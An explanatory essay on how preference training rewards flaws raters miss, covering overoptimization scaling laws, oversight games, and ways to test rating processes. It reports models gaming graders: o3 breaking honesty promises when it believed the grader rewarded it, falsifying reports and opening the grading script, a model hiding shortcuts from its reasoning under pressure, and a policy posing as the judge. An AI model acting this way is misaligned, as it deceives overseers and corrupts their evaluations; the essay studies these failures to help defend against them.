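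Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, developed this idea in two fictional dialogues. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security expert imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. Random testing would never find one of these inputs, even at a billion tries per second until the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might.

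The expert adds that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that selects for misbehavior can reach states that chance never would, whether or not an intelligent attacker is behind it. Preference training selects for approval, so the objection applies to it even if the policy has no intention of fooling anyone.

The dialogue also warns against relying on many weak defenses. Hiding an encryption key in seven places is little better than hiding it in two, because a trick that reveals the first two will probably reveal the rest. Adding raters and critics that share a blind spot has the same weakness. Yudkowsky accepts that extra layers can be useful, but wants the main defense not to depend on outwitting the attacker.

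### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000

Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's outputs has a flaw that raters would miss. The chance that at least one such output appears among 10,000 is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Now suppose that better raters and a critic catch 99% of these flaws, so only one output in 100,000 would get past them. The chance falls to

1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

With a million outputs, the chance of finding the exploit returns to 99.995%. A million isn't many for a training run. Ouyang and colleagues had a pool of 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, and sampling 32 answers to each would produce 992,000 outputs. The exploit still exists under the better evaluation, but it takes 100 times as many outputs to find.

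The harm from the 1% of cases that evaluation misses depends on why it misses them. If raters have a 99% chance of catching a flaw each time they see it, the policy gains nothing by repeating it, because 99 rejections outweigh one approval. But suppose the flaw has 100 equally common versions, and raters always catch 99 of them and never catch the last. The overall catch rate is still 99%, but raters approve the last version every time, so training can make it more common. The security objection is much stronger in this second case.

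Training can also reward an exploit before any rater sees it. A reward model that has learned from ordinary comparisons to favor confident answers may give a high score to a confident falsehood of a kind no rater has seen.

### What limits the search

Training reinforces only what the policy produces, which rules out many exploits that exist in principle. If an exploit needs three unusual steps, each with an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, it will appear about once in a billion outputs. This protection holds if each step is useless without the others. But if the first step alone makes raters slightly more likely to approve, training can make it common, then do the same with the second and third, without having to find all three at once.

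An exploit also has to earn more reward than honest work. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) applies this condition to AI agents that are rewarded for completing a task and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Training can favor breaking the rule when that earns more on average than following it, even after the penalties.

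The same reasoning works for raters. Say that an approval is worth 1, honest work wins approval with probability h, raters catch the exploit with probability q, and a caught exploit costs a penalty of c. The exploit pays better if

(1 − q) − qc > h

With no penalty for a caught exploit, raters remove the incentive to use it if they catch it more than 10% of the time on a task where honest work succeeds 90% of the time. Where honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, they need to catch it more than 80% of the time. A penalty as large as the reward halves these thresholds to 5% and 40%. Evaluation can therefore remove the incentive without catching every instance, which is the best answer to the security objection. This works least well on tasks the policy can't yet do.

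However, the catch rate has to stay above the threshold even for the best-hidden version of the exploit, and Baum argues that more training can make an agent better at evading its monitor. Improving the monitor helps, but Baum expects a continuing contest between agents and monitors in which even one loss might be unacceptable. This concern is about agents capable of causing major harm, and an undetected padded summary does far less damage.

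The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the search. As explained in the first section, the best attainable policy multiplies an answer's starting odds by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty's strength. Suppose an exploit starts at odds of 1 to 100,000, β is 0.1, and all other answers have equal scores.

| Share of raters who prefer the exploit | Odds multiply by | Exploit's share of outputs at the optimum |
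|---|---|---|
| 76% | about 100,000 | about half |
| 60% | 58 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 40% | 1/58 | about 1 in 6 million |

A moderate improvement in raters can thus keep a rare exploit rare, even if most raters still fall for it. But a policy may have many exploits. If 1,000 exploits each started at 1 in 100,000 and 60% of raters preferred each of them, together they would make up about 37% of outputs at the optimum. Raising β to 1 would keep even the exploit that 76% of raters prefer at about 1 in 32,000, but it would limit rare good answers just as strongly.

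### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained and tested smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

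They tried two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the starting quality is zero, the gold score R approximately follows

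Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Here a describes the initial gain and b describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β isn't the penalty strength above.) With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

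Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and at a higher level. More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments didn't yield an explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many extra ratings are worth buying.

A smaller b can greatly increase the number of samples needed to over-optimize. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Halving b doubles the quality at the peak and moves it to d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, more than anyone will draw.

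Reinforcement learning can move a model much farther than blind sampling can, because each step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled the divergence. The distances for the two methods aren't directly comparable, since reinforcement learning also had to move farther to achieve the same gain. Still, a defense that makes blind sampling hopeless may only delay reinforcement learning, which learns from its successes.

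Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance, true quality was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

They also show that random error alone wouldn't produce the decline. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so expected quality keeps rising as the score does. They attribute the decline mainly to features such as length, which stop indicating quality when the policy takes them to extremes.

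Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with quality measured by GPT-4's comparisons.

### When fresh ratings are enough

Developers can collect new ratings during training and use them to replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that if training covers the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, final quality rises by

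b × d × ln k

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69bd. The calculation assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test these assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

As the first section explained, new ratings correct only exploits that don't fool the rater. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's ratings were correct by definition, so the experiments couldn't include raters who are fooled. Gao and colleagues describe this as their main limitation.

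Fixing problems as they appear can be a sensible policy, even according to Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the same security expert considers it reasonable for software that doesn't handle money or valuable data and can't injure anyone if it fails. Companies have also succeeded this way in riskier fields. PayPal didn't expect fraud to be a major problem when it started, and owed much of its success to learning how to fight it.

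PayPal could learn from fraud because the losses eventually showed up in its accounts. Wordy summaries are also easy to notice and correct in the next round of training. But if a policy learns to write code with security holes that reviewers miss, there may be no sign of the problem until someone attacks the code, and by then many people may be running it.

### Whether evaluators keep up with stronger models

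A catch rate that is high enough today may be too low for the next model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". They gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role, as in chess. The probability that the Guard wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H and E_G are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard in that game. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, which they took from the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena.

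They also calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would give a 51% chance overall. The last column shows the calculated success rate when the final model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Success of oversight |
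|---|---|---|
| Mafia: five villagers look for a hidden enemy | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate: a judge decides between two debaters | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for sabotage in a program | Both sides improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames: a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the escaping AI barely does | 9.4% |

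These rates fall further for stronger systems. The Wargames result shows that overseers can gain more from greater ability than the systems they oversee and still fail, presumably because they can start too far behind.

Backdoor Code most closely resembles the problem of hidden flaws, but its results are mixed. Stronger saboteurs won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the reviewer. The backdoors were also simple and would often have been obvious to people.

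These games had no human raters, and the models were told to beat the overseer, so the percentages don't predict how often raters will fail. They are more useful as a reason to measure the skill of both sides. Suppose a critic and a policy start out evenly matched, and a new generation adds 100 points to the critic's skill at finding flaws but 200 to the policy's skill at hiding them. The critic's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%, even though it has improved.

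### Training that hides the problem

Better evaluation can also teach a model when it needs to behave well. A late version of OpenAI's o3 kept or broke its promise of honesty depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. It behaved similarly on a second test by Højmark and colleagues, where it could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports.

They also used the method on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader supposedly preferred one style, and users or OpenAI's leadership the other. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

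These results matter here because a model that does good work however it is graded and one that does whatever the grader rewards can behave identically when the grader is accurate. Training then has nothing to penalize in the second model, which may cheat as soon as the grader is weaker. The experiments involved beliefs about an automatic grader, so human ratings could have a different effect.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example of what can happen when training penalizes a sign of cheating. A small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2%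 to 36.4%.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who looked only at the wording would have thought the problem was more than half solved. In a comparable run where the reward process could no longer see the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

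More training doesn't always lead to more cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers can evidently reduce cheating, though measured rates include only the cheating that testers recognize.

### Closing off a whole class of exploits

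Yudkowsky prefers defenses that remove an assumption to ones that protect it. An ordinary programmer might store users' passwords in a file and try to stop attackers from reading it. A better system stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but can't turn back into one. An attacker who reads the file then doesn't get a working password.

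Some measures similarly remove an exploit from ratings. When a mechanical checker verifies a proof, for example, nobody has to notice an invalid step. The table gives other examples, each of which leaves a related exploit open.

| Measure | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A computer checks every step of a formal proof | An invalid step | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
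| A program looks up every quotation in its source | An invented quotation | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim |
| The policy can't access the grading script | Reading what the script checks | Guessing what it checks |
| The reward process can't see the written reasoning | Directly rewarding the model for hiding shortcuts in its reasoning | Taking shortcuts in the answer |

The third row addresses a behavior seen in practice. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 looked for or opened the grader in up to a third of samples on some tests.

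Larger samples don't weaken these measures as they did in the example with a million outputs. A quotation checker that works correctly will reject the millionth invented quotation just as it rejected the first. But it has to be right about every case, because training will also reward outputs that exploit its mistakes. If it accepts any matching three-word phrase, for example, the policy could pass the check by attaching invented text to a real fragment.

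Blocking one kind of exploit can also shift training toward another, such as misleading use of real quotations. But raters no longer have to check whether quotations exist, so they can spend that time checking whether the source supports the claim.

A program can't verify most advice, analysis or creative writing. Yudkowsky's rule for advanced AI is never to run a search that would cause harm if it succeeded. Applied strictly to preference training, the rule would forbid optimizing for approval on tasks where nobody can recognize a serious flaw. Developers would give up some of the improvement they want most, since these are often the tasks on which people need the most help. A less drastic choice is to train on such tasks with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, and save the heaviest optimization for work people or programs can check.

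## How to test a rating process before training on it

A developer can measure how easily a rating process accepts bad work before training any policy on its ratings. The table lists tests from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones cost more.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs with known verdicts | How often raters err on what the policy writes now | How they handle flaws that are still rare |
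| Outputs with inserted flaws | How often raters catch particular kinds of flaw | Whether training will produce other kinds |
| Wrong outputs that earlier raters accepted | Whether the new process catches what the old one missed | Whether a policy can learn to get past the new process |
| Policies trained with and without the new measures, judged by stronger evaluators | Whether the measures lead to a better policy | Whether this holds for longer training, other tasks, or flaws the evaluators also miss |

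The stronger evaluators can be experts with ample time, or an automatic check where one exists.

### How many flawed outputs a test needs

Suppose unassisted raters accept 40% of wrong outputs, and the developer hopes that a critic will lower this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of flawed outputs each group of raters must judge is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

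Here p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.3 and p̄ is their average, 0.35, which gives about 356 in each group. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 1,470 in each group.

Only flawed outputs count toward these numbers. If 30% of ordinary outputs are flawed, each group has to judge nearly 1,200 outputs to see 356 flawed ones. If 5% are flawed, each group has to judge more than 7,000. Inserting flaws into outputs takes much less work. The test still has to include sound outputs, as a qualification test for raters does.

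The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, but a careless rater is likely to be careless on every output. The earlier correction for correlated judges applies here. With 20 flawed outputs per rater and a correlation of only 0.05 between one rater's judgments, 356 becomes about 694. Simulating the whole experiment handles such complications better. Recchia and colleagues did this before their study of confirmation bias and estimated that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions per person.

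### Sandwiching

All these tests need ground truth, which is scarce on the tasks where raters most need help. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task on which the model does better than unassisted people but worse than experts. Non-experts then judge the model's work with whatever help the researchers want to test. For example, people who can't program might judge code with a critic's help. Experts only supply the correct verdicts. If the assisted non-experts come close to those verdicts, the same help may also work for experts on tasks beyond their own ability.

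Bowman and colleagues ran a sandwiching test in which people questioned an unreliable assistant. The participants may have done well largely by deferring to the assistant, so a good average isn't enough. Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether a method does better than accepting the model's verdict. They knew of no public test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than just showing them the answer that a leading model had chosen to defend.

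For a critic, the equivalent baseline is to reject every output it objects to. Suppose the critic objects to 70% of flawed outputs and 15% of sound ones. If raters who read its critiques reject outputs at the same rates, they add cost but are no more accurate than the critic alone. They would still look like a success if they were compared only with unassisted raters, who reject 60% of flawed outputs.

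Two quicker checks can show whether a critic is worth testing at all. A developer can compare the critic's verdicts with those of unassisted raters, and look at whether raters open fewer sources or run fewer tests when they have a critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, a critic reduced the judge's false-accept rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed. In the other two it made no difference; the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it could read the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both checks are easy to do.

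### Ready-made flaws

*FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues' collection of expert-annotated solutions, can be used for sandwiching tests. Models that do poorly on part of the collection can also stand in for human raters in a cheap trial run. The table shows how often the best model and human experts identified the same error as the annotators. The percentages refer to flawed sentences for law, Lojban and surgery, and to whole solutions or arguments for the other subjects.

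| Material | Usable items | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 222 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 1,266 | 77% | 60% |
| US contract and evidence law | 40 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 212 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 120 | 87% | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 382 | 69% | not measured |
| University-level mathematics | 190 | 87% | not measured |

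These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the human figures are rough, partly because a single clinician judged the medical questions and experts can describe the same error in different ways. But where models already outperform the available experts, sandwiching works only if a panel of experts, or experts with much more time, can still establish the truth.

The collection also shows why raters should have to name the flaw. Some of its arguments correctly call a Python program right or wrong but give faulty reasons. The best model identified what was wrong with these arguments only 40% of the time, and experts did so 26% of the time. A test that records only "accept" or "reject" would give full credit to a rater who rejected a bad program because of a nonexistent bug, even though that rater may well accept the next bad program.

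### Outputs that got past earlier raters

A developer can collect flaws that are hard for people to see by having experts look for wrong outputs among those that earlier raters accepted. This is expensive. Suppose 30% of outputs are wrong, and raters accept 40% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. Then 16% of accepted outputs are wrong, and experts have to check about 2,225 of them to find 356 wrong ones. At $50 per check, that costs over $111,000. The cost is far lower when the outputs are programs with a thorough set of hidden tests.

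The comparison group must be new raters without the added help. The developer chose these outputs because the earlier raters had accepted them, so any new group would look better than the old one, even if the critic or the extra time did nothing.

Best-of-n sampling makes the test even harder because it selects the answers the evaluator likes most. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used it to preview the effects of training with little compute. The group sampled 50 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them with a weaker judge model, and calculated what would happen if the policy shifted toward the highest-scoring answers. On a set of ten programming questions, stronger selection raised the judge's approval while accuracy fell. With a critic, approval was lower and accuracy was higher. But on abstract visual puzzles, selection by the same judge without a critic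 raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A developer therefore has to run this test on each kind of task.

The full version, with critiques and rebuttals, cost about $500 per question, nearly all of it for 50,000 rebuttals. With human raters, a reward model could select the top-scoring answers so that people judge only those. The method can find only exploits the starting model already produces, and it can't show a trick spreading from one question to the next, as can happen in reinforcement learning.

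### Training with and without the measures

The strongest test is to train two policies from the same starting model on the same prompts, one using ratings collected with the added measures and one using ratings collected without them. Experts then judge the outputs without knowing which policy produced them. Ordinary raters should judge them too, since a policy can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to spot.

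Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a comparison in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), with an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge and the correct answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall. With a critic trained alongside the policy, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and the peak lasted through much more training. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

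Experts should judge versions of each policy from several points in its training run. The policy with the critic learned more slowly, so an early comparison would have favored the one without it. Comparing only the best version of each policy would also understate the difference, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

Training also exposed a problem that tests of a finished critic would have missed. In early runs, the critic learned to win on almost every problem by writing long critiques, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. In other early runs, using a critic that didn't train with the policy was no better than using none. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found that a fixed critic did about as well as an optimized one. The two experiments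 used different tasks, judges and methods, so it's unclear why their results differ. Evidently, though, a good result from best-of-n sampling doesn't guarantee a good result from training.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured how such training affects people. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a contest with a much smaller model, the verifier. Each round worked as follows:

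1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The larger model practiced two roles. As a "helpful prover", it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky prover", it earned them for incorrect solutions that did.
3. The new solutions joined the examples for the next verifier.

Seventy-five people then judged solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each, and gave almost 16,000 verdicts. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. When the helpful prover was trained with the verifier, people judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than the starting model did. It solved fewer than the model trained only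 for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

They also measured how much training it took to break each verifier, by training new sneaky provers against it and counting the steps until one found an exploit. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training computation withstood every attack for 8,000 steps. New provers could still break a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training computation until the fourth round. Developers could report the same step count for a reward model trained on a new rating process, because it directly measures how much harder the process makes exploits to find.

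These results come from easy problems whose correct answers were available during training. The evidence on how well people catch the sneaky prover is weaker. In a pilot with ten people, accuracy fell on solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

### Spending one budget three ways

To decide which measure to buy, the developer should calculate the cost of each additional flaw caught as well as the accuracy. The numbers in this example are invented.

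Raters judge 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are flawed, for ten minutes each at $30 an hour. By the search model used earlier, they catch 52% of the flaws, or 156, and miss 144. They also wrongly reject 70 of the 700 sound outputs, so they accept 774 outputs in all. Fifty of the missed flaws are cases of one exploit that neither the raters nor the critic can recognize. The developer has another $5,000, which could pay for one of the following:

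- **More time.** Ten more minutes per output raises the share of flaws caught to 59%.
- **Experts.** At $50 per output, they recheck 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs and recognize 80% of the flaws in them.
- **A critic.** It costs $1 per output to run, plus eight minutes of rater time to check its comments. It reports half of the flaws that raters miss, and raters accept 80% of those reports.

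| Measure | Additional flaws caught | Cost per flaw | Cases of the exploit caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | 21 | $238 | 0 |
| Experts | 15 | $333 | 5 |
| Critic | 58 | $86 | 0 |

The critic is by far the cheapest way to catch flaws, but only the experts find the exploit, which training would make more common. Splitting the money evenly would be better than spending it all on either. The critic would still catch about 29 flaws on half of the outputs, and the experts could check 50 outputs, which would give them about a 93% chance of catching the exploit at least once. A real comparison should also count the sound outputs that each measure causes raters to reject.

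### Warning signs during training

A process that passes these tests can still fail later, when the policy has had longer to adapt. The clearest sign is that raters approve more and more outputs while expert audits find no improvement. Single audits are noisy, however. With 200 outputs in each and accuracy around 70%, a difference of up to nine percentage points between two audits could be chance, so the developer needs to look at the trend over several. Other changes are cheaper to monitor:

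- Raters still catch the usual inserted flaws, but experts find more errors in the fresh outputs that raters accept.
- Raters give shorter reasons for their verdicts. In the run without a critic by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.
- Raters take longer to reach correct verdicts, as they did when Kirchner's model trained only for correctness.
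- Outputs contain text aimed at the evaluator. Kenton's policy began to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its outputs before a third of the training was over.
- The policy more often declares that the question itself is faulty.
- The critic almost never concedes that an output is sound, or its critiques keep getting longer.

Each of these changes is a reason to run the next expert audit sooner, though none proves that raters are being fooled. Developers should save the policy at regular intervals so that, if the audit finds a problem, experts can check earlier versions to find the last one that was still improving.
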